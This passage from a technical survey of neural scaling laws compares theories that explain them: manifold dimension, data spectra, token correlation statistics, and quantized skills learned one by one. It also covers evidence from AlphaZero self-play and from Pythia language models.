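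*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a straight line to the earlier part of a run, warning that nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably until the run is long enough to approach it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) instead fits the S-curve to results from a system that proves theorems, and its estimate of the ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the fit left out some of the data. It still treats this estimate as a supplement to long runs, since nobody can observe the true ceiling.

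### Why the starting model matters

How well a model does after reinforcement learning also depends on the pretraining before it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models with a lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning. The pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling of the S-curve for models with 20 million parameters, the only size with enough data to fit the curve. Continued progress in pretraining could therefore keep raising the ceiling.

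Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies a model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training mostly shifted the model towards approaches it already used. Still, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the earlier ones. Some of these strategies may have been too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

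On many tests, especially in mathematics, training made the model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts. This supports the sceptic in Patel's debate. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training raised both the success rate on one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that reweighting existing strategies could produce either result, so solving more BoxNet problems does not prove that the model learned new strategies.

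A narrowing range of strategies could cause a plateau. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes a common problem called entropy collapse, in which the model's answers become so uniform that it stops exploring. Keeping the answers varied might postpone the plateau.

### Playing strength without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns board games without any human examples. It plays against itself, using a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained many small versions of AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters.

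They measured results with the Elo rating, the system used for chess players. In its underlying model, each player has a strength γ, and player *i*'s expected score against player *j* is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ), with a draw counting as half a win. The rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ, so if it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of scale, strength follows a power law in scale.

Playing strength grew with network size N as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago when agents trained for long enough. Strength grew with training computation C as C^0.55 in both games when the network size was the best one for each amount of computation. An agent with ten times its opponent's training computation can expect a score of about 78%, and one with a hundred times can expect about 93%. The trend broke only near perfect play. In Connect Four, the agents beyond the break were within ten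 rating points of a program that plays perfectly.

Substituting the power law into the expected score gives

expected score = 1 / (1 + (C_opponent / C)^0.55)

which is Khatri's S-curve with a ceiling of 1, a start of 0 and the midpoint at the opponent's computation. The score against any one opponent must flatten, while the strength behind it keeps growing as a power law. A flat success rate can therefore mean only that the test has become too easy. That can't explain Khatri's ceiling of 0.645, since the model was still failing on about a third of its attempts, but it is a reason to distrust plateaus near the top of a scale. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also found Elo scores much more predictable than average rewards in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Its forecasts held for up to a hundred times more computation.

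These results count against the idea that power-law scaling requires human data, or that learning systems naturally stop improving at the level of human players. The evidence comes from small games and small networks, and it concerns playing strength rather than prediction error. Neumann and Gros found that a network's loss on positions labelled by a perfect player poorly predicted how well it played. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds Oware and Checkers, and reports that some of the four games follow a power law over only part of the range.

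The same work also finds that a few positions, mostly near the opening, occur in a great many games, and that the frequency of the others falls roughly as a power of their rank. Even random play produces this power law, because each move splits the possible games into more branches.

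## Theories based on the shape of the data

In most explanations of scaling laws, according to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), training turns a power law in the data, like the one in AlphaZero's board positions, into a power law in the loss. Related geometric theories treat the data as points on a surface that the network has to approximate.

### Four regimes

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four cases in which either the network or the dataset grows while the other stays fixed.

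| What grows | What stays fixed | Name of the regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A small network | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width of the network | A small dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Data | A very large network | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data |
| Parameters | A very large dataset | Resolution-limited | Depends on the data |

In the variance-limited cases, the loss approaches a plateau, and the exponent describes how fast the remaining gap shrinks. To see why the exponent is 1, suppose a network had to learn a single number, the mean of some noisy measurements. With D measurements, its estimate would typically be off by an amount proportional to 1/√D. The loss is lowest at the true mean and curves upward on either side, so a small error adds a loss proportional to the error squared. The extra loss therefore falls as 1/D. A real network has many parameters, but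 the argument still holds if the result of training changes smoothly when the data change slightly. In a wide network, the random starting values of the neurons average out in the same way, so the extra loss falls as 1/width.

Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 for several network designs, datasets and loss functions. They used networks of about a thousand parameters trained on far more examples than that, and very wide networks trained on about a hundred examples. The argument assumes little about the data, so we can't learn anything specific to language or images from the result. Kaplan's exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for the amount of text are far below 1 and belong to the resolution-limited cases.

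*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that both kinds of exponent apply to the same model at the same time, so the word "regime" can mislead. Adding more of the resource that is limiting the model lowers the loss with an exponent that depends on the data, while adding more of the other resource brings the loss closer to a plateau with exponent 1.

### Covering a surface with pieces

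A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but almost all random lists of that length would look like static. Real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the lighting or the angle of an object. They lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface inside the space of all possible lists. The manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it occupies three-dimensional space.

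Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived a scaling law from this picture. Suppose a network with N parameters divides the surface into about N pieces and fits a simple function on each. Halving the width of the pieces takes four times as many of them in two dimensions, eight times as many in three, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The width s is therefore

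s ∝ N^(−1/d)

On each piece, the network approximates a curved function with a linear one. The linear function can match the height and slope of the curve, so the error comes from its bending and grows as s². The squared error grows as s⁴, which gives

L ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

Linear pieces are a natural choice because many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so these networks compute functions made of linear pieces. Constant pieces would give an exponent of 2/d. More generally, *Precision Machine Learning* explains that if the pieces are polynomials of degree n, the error before squaring falls as N^(−(n+1)/d). Cross-entropy has the same exponent as squared error, since a small mistake in the predicted probabilities adds a loss proportional to its square.

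Bahri and colleagues apply similar reasoning to data. With a very large network and D training examples, neighbouring examples are about D^(−1/d) apart, and the network has to interpolate between them. The exponent for data should then also be about 4/d.

| Intrinsic dimension | Exponent 4/d | Increase in parameters that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 2 times |
| 8 | 0.50 | 4 times |
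| 20 | 0.20 | 32 times |
| 53 | 0.075 | about 9,700 times |
| 90 | 0.044 | about 6 million times |

Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies a dimension of 4/0.076, or about 53.

A large dimension would also help explain why the curve is smooth. In 53 dimensions, halving the width of the pieces takes 2^53 times as many parameters, or about 9 × 10^15. The width would shrink by only 24% between Kaplan's smallest model, with 768 parameters, and his largest, with 1.5 billion. Sharma and Kaplan find it reasonable that performance should change smoothly when the resolution changes by a modest factor, and the resolution changes by only a modest factor across the whole experiment. But this also makes a straight line weaker evidence for their formula, because almost any smooth relation between width and loss would look like a power law over such a narrow range of widths.

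### Tests with a known dimension

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on data whose dimension they controlled. They created a "teacher", a network with random parameters whose output depended on 2 to 19 input numbers, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate it. The teacher could label unlimited examples, so lack of data never limited the students.

They measured the dimension from the activity of the students' last hidden layer by comparing each point's distances to its nearest neighbours. On a surface with more dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours are at more similar distances from it. The measured dimension closely matched 4/α, where α is the exponent of the student's loss. They also replaced the squared error with other powers of the error. For power p, the theory predicts an exponent of 2p/d, where d is the dimension, and their results agreed.

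A further experiment shows why the dimension alone may not determine the exponent. The function to be learned was the sum of three teacher networks, each with three inputs of its own. The data then had about nine dimensions, but the loss fell as quickly as it would in three, because a student can learn the three functions separately. When a problem has simple structure of this kind, the exponent is larger than 4/d. The prediction is therefore a minimum, α ≥ 4/d, with equality only for functions that lack such structure.

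A small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, matched the formula well, but the power laws were less clear on three other image collections. Bahri's team also found the relation "less clear" for standard image datasets. When they merged the 100 categories of a collection similar to CIFAR-10 into fewer, broader ones, the exponent for data did not change, whereas adding noise to images changed it considerably. This fits the idea that the exponent depends on the shape of the inputs rather than on the labels.

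For language, Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 dimensions in GPT-2-small, rather than the 53 that equality would require. This satisfies the inequality, since 0.076 is above 4/90, or 0.044, but so would any dimension above 53. The measurement is also uncertain, because their method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates beyond that. Within a single passage of text they found only about 7 dimensions, and they concluded that one number may not describe the surface well.

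The theory describes the reducible loss, but Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 describes the whole loss. Hoffmann's exponent for parameters, 0.34, applies to the reducible loss and implies a dimension of about 12, which is much further from the measured 90. The teacher-student experiments support the theory well, but results from language models offer little support for the exact formula.

The theory allows the power law to end in several ways, none of which depends on human performance. The network may overfit a limited dataset, or the loss may reach the level set by the data's own unpredictability. Sharma and Kaplan also suggest that the surface might be like a pancake, so thin that only very large networks can make use of its thickness. Those networks would have more dimensions to divide up, and the curve would become shallower. They expected the power law to last longer in higher dimensions,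 with the logarithm of the largest network that follows it growing in proportion to d. Their teacher experiments agreed, although they had to choose an arbitrary loss to stand in for the unpredictability of real data.

### From strong patterns to weak ones

A power law can also arise from the spectrum of the data. In a large collection of photographs, for example, the pixel values vary most along one direction, which might correspond to overall brightness. The second direction is the one with the most variation among those independent of the first, and so on. Each direction is a pattern, and its strength, or eigenvalue, is the amount of variation along it. The spectrum is the list of these strengths from largest to smallest.

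Suppose the k-th pattern has a strength of k^(−(1+a)). A network that has learned the strongest n patterns, and none of the others, has an error equal to the combined strength of the rest:

error = Σₖ₌ₙ₊₁^∞ k^(−(1+a)) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(1+a)) dk = n^(−a) / a

If a is 0.5, the error is 0.2 after the model has learned 100 patterns and 0.02 after it has learned 10,000. If the number of patterns learned grows in proportion to the parameters or the training examples, the loss follows a power law with exponent a.

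This calculation also gives a reason for smoothness, since learning one more pattern removes only about a/n of the remaining error, or 0.005% when a is 0.5 and n is 10,000. The loss falls in steps, but they are too small to see. A break would require a gap in the spectrum, with many patterns of similar strength followed by much weaker ones. The power law comes from the assumption about the strengths, and the loss would fall exponentially if they did.

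Bahri and colleagues derived the same exponent without assuming that the network learns the patterns strictly in order. The derivation applies to random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the final layer and the rest of the network keeps its random starting values. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, the exponents for data and model size both matched the one from the spectrum. Bahri and colleagues used squared error, which makes the mathematics tractable, but language models are trained with a different loss.

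The theory connects to the geometric one because patterns on a surface resemble waves. The number of different waves with up to f cycles across a d-dimensional surface grows as f^d, so the k-th wave has about k^(1/d) cycles. If the model's features vary smoothly, the strength of a wave typically falls as a power of its number of cycles, and therefore as a power of k, and a is inversely proportional to d. The loss falls slowly when d is large because the surface has a long tail of weak patterns.

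### When the patterns run out

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, checked whether real data have such a spectrum. They analysed CIFAR-10 images and Wikipedia articles, using GPT-2 to turn each token into a list of 768 numbers. In both datasets, the strengths of the patterns fell roughly as a power law, without a gap, from about the tenth pattern onwards for a few orders of magnitude. The power law ended near the number of examples or the number of values per example, whichever was smaller. Passing the images through random ReLU units extended the power law, but a linear transformation did not.

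They then solved a model with N features, D training examples and M underlying patterns in the data. With suitable regularisation and N and D below M, the loss closely follows

L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^a − (1/M)^a

The table shows this formula for a network with 1,000 features and an exponent a of 0.5, assuming M is large enough that the last term is negligible.

| Training examples | Loss (arbitrary units) | Distance above the plateau |
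|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.0015 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.00016 |

Between 10 and 100 examples, the loss falls by a factor of about three, consistent with an exponent of 0.5. The loss then levels off at 0.0316, because 1,000 features cannot represent more than about 1,000 patterns. Near this plateau, ten times the data shrinks the gap between the loss and the plateau by a factor of almost ten, which corresponds to Bahri's variance-limited exponent of 1. More features would lower the plateau, so the power law continues as long as the number of features (N) and the number of examples (D) grow together.

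The curve ends differently when the network has learned every pattern in the data. If both N and D exceed M and the answers contain no noise, the loss drops suddenly to zero. If the answers are noisy, the loss caused by noise falls as 1/D from then on, whatever the value of a. For a language model, whose exponent is well below 1, the curve would therefore become steeper before reaching its floor. Maloney and colleagues warn that they assume the noise is independent between examples, which may not be true of text. They saw no sign of this ending in published results for language models, and M for natural text is unknown.

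In this model, the intrinsic dimension of the data depended on a and did not change when Maloney and colleagues varied M, the number of patterns. The exponent therefore can't be used to predict how far the curve will continue.

The model assumes a network that can learn every pattern, given enough features and examples. This assumption rules out a plateau caused by the architecture, so the model cannot explain why transformers have not levelled off. It only shows what follows if transformers can represent the whole spectrum.

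### Measurements in trained networks

Until recently, researchers could not check on realistic networks whether larger models really learn from weaker patterns, because the calculation was too expensive. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a cheaper method. Their patterns are combinations of a network's outputs that change together when its parameters change. A pattern is strong if small changes to the parameters have a large effect on it. They define the spectral position as

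spectral position = Σₖ gₖ pₖ

where pₖ is the k-th pattern's share of the total strength and gₖ is the share of the current error signal that lies along it. For a network with three patterns whose shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the position is 0.7 if all the remaining error concerns the strongest and 0.1 if it all concerns the weakest. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that they could compute the total from ordinary training signals without finding the individual patterns. This less than doubled the cost of training.

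The experiments used networks of the Llama 2 design in several sizes, some trained on short stories and others on images predicted pixel by pixel. In both cases the loss followed a scaling law, and the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. In small networks it stopped falling before training ended. Larger networks reached lower values, which suggests that they were still learning from patterns too weak for the small ones to use.

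These results fit the spectral theory, and they come from transformers rather than models with random features. However, they do not test the theory's main prediction. The spectral position would fall in any network that learned strong patterns before weak ones, whether or not the strengths followed a power law, and the experiment does not derive the exponent of the loss from a measured spectrum. Nikolaou and colleagues also say that explaining the mechanism would require experiments that change the spectrum directly. They used small datasets to keep the experiments practical.

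### Do scaling laws belong to the data?

If the spectrum determines the exponent, scaling laws may be mainly a property of the data. Any sufficiently flexible network would then follow a power law on natural text or images, because such data contain ever finer detail. A network ten times larger would learn about ten times as many patterns, but each additional pattern would reduce the error by less. A better architecture would mostly lower the curve without changing its general shape, which would explain why design changes in Hestness's experiments mostly moved the curve up or down.

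The phrase "sufficiently flexible" makes this argument hard to test. If a network's loss levels off early, a defender of this view can always say that the network was not flexible enough. Without an independent test of flexibility, we cannot use the argument to predict which architectures will keep improving. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also reports power laws in the loss for data that have none, so a power law in the loss does not always require one in the data.

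Another objection is that the spectral explanation, even if correct, does not account for useful abilities. A spectrum describes only how much each quantity varies and how pairs of quantities vary together. A network trained on random numbers with the same spectrum as a collection of text could show the same scaling curve without learning anything resembling a language. Maloney's model produces the curve even though its features are random, so the curve does not prove that a network has found a good internal description of the world.

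The warning about abilities is sound, but the objection doesn't show that the loss on real text depends only on the spectrum. Whether "bank" refers to money or a river depends on combinations of words, and a network that used only correlations between pairs of words would presumably level off at a higher loss than today's models reach. So the structure behind a model's abilities also affects its loss, even if this can't be seen in the exponent.

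### Text is discrete

Geometric theories assume that a small movement along the surface changes the right answer only slightly. Text does not look like that. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and there is nothing halfway between two words. Sharma and Kaplan avoid part of this problem by defining the surface through the network's internal activity, which is continuous. That makes the theory applicable to text, but does not guarantee that the correct prediction varies smoothly along the surface. (A theory based on percolation, the study of how random links join points into clusters, allows for both continuous surfaces and separate clusters.)

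Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from discrete tokens instead. Their theory uses two properties of a text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. They model this correlation as decaying as n^(−β). The second is how quickly the lowest achievable loss approaches its limit as the number of preceding tokens, n, increases. The gap to that limit shrinks as n^(−γ).

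With D training tokens, random variation in the counts is about 1/√D, so a network can only detect correlations stronger than that. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest distance it can use:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The reducible loss is then proportional to (n*)^(−γ), or

L − L∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For example, if β were 1 and γ were 0.3, a hundred times as much text would make the useful context ten times as long and halve the reducible loss, so the exponent for data would be 0.15. In this theory the curve declines smoothly because slightly more text makes slightly more context useful. The curve levels off when the useful context becomes longer than the network's context window, or when the loss reaches the unpredictability that remains even with unlimited context.

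Cagnetta and colleagues measured the two properties on short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on Wikipedia articles. γ was about 0.33 for the stories and 0.27 for the articles. They then trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style networks on different amounts of each text. The slopes agreed well with the predictions, particularly for networks that could read longer contexts, even though they had not adjusted any constants to fit the results. This is a much more specific success than finding that GPT-2's dimension exceeds 53. However, they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, because there are too many possible contexts to count directly. The theory also covers only the effect of the amount of data, and they tested it on just two collections of text.

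### Networks that change their features

The spectral derivations assume that a network's features stay fixed while it learns. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that this is a good approximation in the "lazy" regime, where a very wide network's parameters barely move from their starting values and training amounts to reweighting existing features. In the "rich" regime, the network develops new features suited to the task, which can greatly reduce the data it needs. Real networks often train far from the lazy regime, so Cagnetta and colleagues think theories with fixed features are of limited use for language models.

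Maloney and colleagues' model reproduces both the power law and the plateau with random features, so they think that learning new features is probably not essential to scaling laws. This is a fair conclusion about the existence of a power law, but not about its exponent, because Bahri's team found that the loss fell noticeably faster with scale when networks learned their features than when the features were random.

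Nikolaou and colleagues examined the same question by freezing every layer except the last. The last layer could learn from weaker patterns when the frozen layers came from a trained network than when those layers were random, at every model size and on both datasets. During ordinary training, the network's outputs became about ten times more sensitive to changes in the parameters, which partly made up for the weakness of the remaining patterns. With frozen random layers, this sensitivity stayed constant.

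Cagnetta's theory depends on feature learning in another way. It assumes that a network quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, so the loss depends mainly on n*. Cagnetta and colleagues expect deep networks to do this, but not shallow networks or models with fixed features, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast for them. If they are right, two architectures could have different exponents on the same text.

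## Theories based on many skills learned one by one

In the theories based on the shape of the data, a network mostly improves gradually. Other theories assume that a network either has a piece of knowledge or lacks it, and that it learns each piece abruptly. The average loss can still fall smoothly if there are enough pieces and each contributes little. The same mechanism might then explain both the smooth loss curve and the sudden jumps in some abilities.

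### A learner that only memorises

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power law with a small exponent. His learner sees a series of items, each with a fixed label, such as words to be sorted into categories. It remembers every label it has seen and never generalises, so it makes an error exactly when an item is new. If item i appears with probability θᵢ, the chance of an error after D examples is

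error = Σᵢ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^D

because (1 − θᵢ)^D is the chance that item i has not appeared yet.

The shape of this curve depends on how common the items are. With 1,000 equally common items, the error falls exponentially, to 37% after 1,000 examples and about 0.005% after 10,000. But suppose the frequencies follow a version of Zipf's law, with the k-th most common item appearing in proportion to k^(−(1+a)). After D examples, the learner has probably seen the items with a frequency above roughly 1/D, which are those up to rank D^(1/(1+a)). The share of the rarer items falls as that rank to the power −a, so

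error ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

The exponent is small when the tail of rare items is heavy. Kaplan's exponent of 0.095 for data would require *a* to be about 0.105, which would make the distribution of items close to Zipf's law for words.

Other frequency distributions give different error curves. If the items fall into groups with very different frequencies, the error declines exponentially in stages, one for each group. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, much faster than in language models.

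Hutter also tried the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of which occurred only once. A power law fit the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster than a power law because the sample contained a limited number of different words.

His analysis also helps explain why learning curves have so little scatter. In a single run, the learner is either right or wrong on each item, so the errors show no visible curve if plotted individually. Their running average is much steadier, and one long run is enough to produce a smooth curve. For a = 0.5, the average's random variation relative to its mean shrinks roughly as D^(−1/3), so a thousand times as much data makes the relative variation ten times smaller.

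Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, and it covers only the effect of the amount of data. The mathematics is not specific to neural networks. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the same kind of power law for the share of situations that a learner has not yet mastered, and notes that neural network theorists found this law independently.

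### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended this idea from memorised items to skills, and from data to network size. They call the pieces quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They assume that a network learns the most often useful quanta first, and that the k-th quantum helps with a share pₖ of predictions:

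pₖ ∝ k^(−(1+a))

In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one quantum, and learning any quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that use it. A network with the first n quanta then has a reducible loss proportional to the combined share of the rest:

L − L∞ ∝ Σₖ₌ₙ₊₁^∞ pₖ ∝ n^(−a)

This is the same sum as in the spectral theory, with frequency of use in place of pattern strength. The result does not depend much on assuming equal benefits. If rarer quanta lower the loss by more, in proportion to −log pₖ, the curve is still a power law apart from a small logarithmic correction.

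If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count, N, so the exponent for parameters is a. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. With D examples, the last quantum it can learn satisfies D × pₙ = τ, so n is proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). The exponent for data is therefore a/(1+a), as in Hutter's model.

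If a = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for parameters and one third for data, the most common quantum helps with 38% of predictions, and the hundredth most common helps with 0.04%.

| Quanta learned | Parameters, relative to the first row | Data, relative to the first row | Predictions whose quantum is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 400 | 4 | 8 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.77% |
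| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.077% |

As with the patterns in a spectrum, the steps soon become too small to see in a plot of the average loss, but they remain visible in a test that depends on only a few quanta. The score on a task will rise suddenly if the task needs one quantum or several that are close together in the order, and gradually if the quanta it needs are far apart. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast when an ability will appear if they could estimate how often it helps predict the training text.

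In the table, data also grows faster than parameters, because each new quantum is rarer than the last. This conflicts somewhat with Hoffmann's finding that the two should grow at about the same rate. If a were 0.34, which is Hoffmann's exponent for parameters, the best number of tokens per parameter would rise by 40% with each tenfold increase in computation, compared with 25% under Hoffmann's own formula.

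### Five hundred small puzzles

To study the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues designed a problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and its position indicates which of 500 subtasks to solve. Each subtask has its own three positions among the other 100 bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones there is even or odd. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third can still make the answer either even or odd. The kth most common subtask appears with frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), so a is 0.4.

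They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, using between 10,000 and 5 million examples when they varied the amount of data. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then fell quickly, usually sooner for the more common subtasks. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, whether they increased the number of training steps, the amount of data or the network size.

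The exponents agreed less well with the theory. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was 0.45. They differ partly because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time scaling as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. This alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The short list of subtasks probably adds to the difference. When a network progresses from solving the 10 most common subtasks to solving the 100 most common, the unsolved share falls by a factor of about 4, compared with 2.5 for an endless list.

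The exponent for data was also well above the prediction when a was small. Michaud's team suspected this was because they stopped each run at its lowest average loss, before the network had learned every subtask it could. But the number of subtasks that the networks eventually learned grew at about the predicted rate.

The experiment shows that many abrupt steps can produce a smooth average in real networks. It doesn't show whether language learning consists of such steps, because the researchers built the separate subtasks and their frequencies into the data.

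### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues then examined Pythia, an openly available series of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings. They measured each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss dropped sharply at a particular model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes.

They explain the gradual curves by proposing that most tokens depend on many quanta, each of which helps a little. But any gradual curve could count as the sum of many small steps. The sharp drops aren't conclusive either, because the team had only one run at each size and could not rule out random variation. They admit that it may be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process, and call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption".

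Unlike the subtasks in the parity problem, which a network has either solved or not, the tokens also did not divide cleanly into learned and unlearned. The Pythia models predicted many tokens almost perfectly, and larger models did so more often, but these tokens contributed little to the average loss. Most of it came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits.

To find individual quanta, the team compared gradients. A token's gradient describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same internal mechanism to predict both. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by gradient similarity. The tokens in many groups shared a recognizable pattern. In one group, every token was the next number in a sequence, even though the numbers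 differed.

If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as the quanta's frequencies. The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083 as the number of parameters grew, so the expected slope was −1.083. The team measured a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. When they tested the method on a parity network with a known slope of −1.4, they got about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is larger than the gap between the measured and expected slopes for the Pythia models.

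The expected slope is doubtful too. Michaud and colleagues fitted the exponent of 0.083 to the total loss of six models, leaving out the largest model because it did not follow the trend. In their theory, the exponent a describes the loss above the floor, so leaving the floor out of the fit makes the exponent too low. Hoffmann's formula includes a floor, and its exponent of 0.34 would imply a slope of −1.34. The measured slope of −1.24 is compatible with either slope, so it is a weak test of the theory.

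The test also used only tokens that the smallest model could already predict, so the groups can reveal only common quanta that even a small network learns, not the rare ones that the scaling law of larger models depends on.

### The two exponents

The relation between the exponents for parameters and data is a better test because it does not require finding quanta. If the exponent for parameters is a, the exponent for data or training steps should be a/(1+a).

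| Experiments | Exponent for parameters | Predicted exponent for data or steps | Measured exponent for data or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037–0.06 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The measured exponent is higher than the relation predicts for Kaplan's models, lower for Pythia, and close for Hoffmann's. But Hoffmann's exponents come from the fit that Besiroglu and colleagues could not reproduce. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from a wider range of studies and concluded that the data were too messy to support or contradict the relation.

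The theory also treats parameters and data as separate limits. It assumes that a larger network can store more quanta but learns each one at the same rate. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same amount of text, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, so more parameters can partly make up for less data.

### Proofs in simplified settings

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly and in order of frequency, without deriving this from how networks train. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived it for a model with the parity skills already built in. The model only has to learn how strongly to use each skill, and that strength is the product of two parameters. Both start small. As one grows, it speeds up the growth of the other, so the strength hardly changes at first, then rises quickly, and finally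 levels off at the correct value. In the limit of unlimited data, the strength of skill k after training time T, as a share of its final value, is

strength = 1 / (1 + c · e^(−r·pₖ·T))

where c is large if the strength starts small, and r depends on the learning rate. The frequency and the training time appear only as a product, so a skill half as common follows the same S-shaped curve but takes twice as long.

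Adding up the errors on all the skills gives Michaud's exponents of a for parameters and a/(1+a) for data and training time. Nam and colleagues also derived an exponent of a/(2+a) for computation, C, assuming the best model size. Learning n quanta takes parameters in proportion to n and training examples in proportion to n^(1+a), so computation grows as n^(2+a). When a is 0.5, the loss falls as C^(−0.2).

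A real network has to discover each skill before it can strengthen it. Nam and colleagues allowed for this delay by adjusting one constant to match how a two-layer network learned a single skill. They then predicted when such a network would learn each of five skills as its training time, data or width increased. The predictions captured the sudden rises in the later skills, the rarest of which was about 13 times less common than the first. They had similar success with a transformer when they varied training time. However, their model can treat each skill separately because the parity skills never overlap.

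Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result for a network that has to find the skills itself. A two-layer "student" network learns to imitate a two-layer "teacher" whose many neurons each compute a different function of the input. The skills could interfere, since one student neuron may be drawn towards several teacher neurons. The proof shows that once the student has learned a teacher neuron, that neuron adds almost nothing to the error, so the student learns the others almost independently. The student makes very little progress on each teacher neuron until a particular time, then learns it rapidly.

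The sum of these steps is a smooth power law only if there are many teacher neurons and their strengths cover a wide range. If their strengths were equal, the student would learn all the teacher neurons at around the same time. The loss stops falling at a level set by the number of neurons in the student, so the power law continues only if the student grows.

In this proof, the loss falls faster with training time than in Michaud's theory. Suppose the k-th teacher neuron contributes k^(−(1+a)) to the squared error. Its strength is the square root of that contribution, and the student learns it in a time inversely proportional to its strength, so the learning time grows only as k^((1+a)/2). The exponent for training time is then 2a/(1+a), twice Michaud's value, while the exponent for network size is still a. Changing the assumption about learning time therefore changes the slope of the curve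 but leaves it smooth. The proof assumes random inputs and teacher neurons that respond to entirely separate directions in them, conditions far from those of a language model.

### Clusters from percolation

Hutter and Michaud assume that frequencies follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to explain why they should, using percolation theory. Brill imagines the possible inputs as points on a grid, and links two neighbouring points if the same function can handle both. A model might need one function for writing sonnets and another for choosing chess moves, so not all neighbours are linked. Since nobody knows the pattern in advance, he treats the links as random.

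When links are rare, the points form many small clusters. Once the share of links passes the percolation threshold, one giant cluster spreads across the grid. At the threshold, there are clusters of every size, and the number of clusters with s points falls as a power of s. Each cluster needs its own function, so Brill treats each cluster as one of Michaud's quanta. Above the threshold, the giant cluster dominates and there is essentially one function to learn, as in Sharma and Kaplan's manifold theory.

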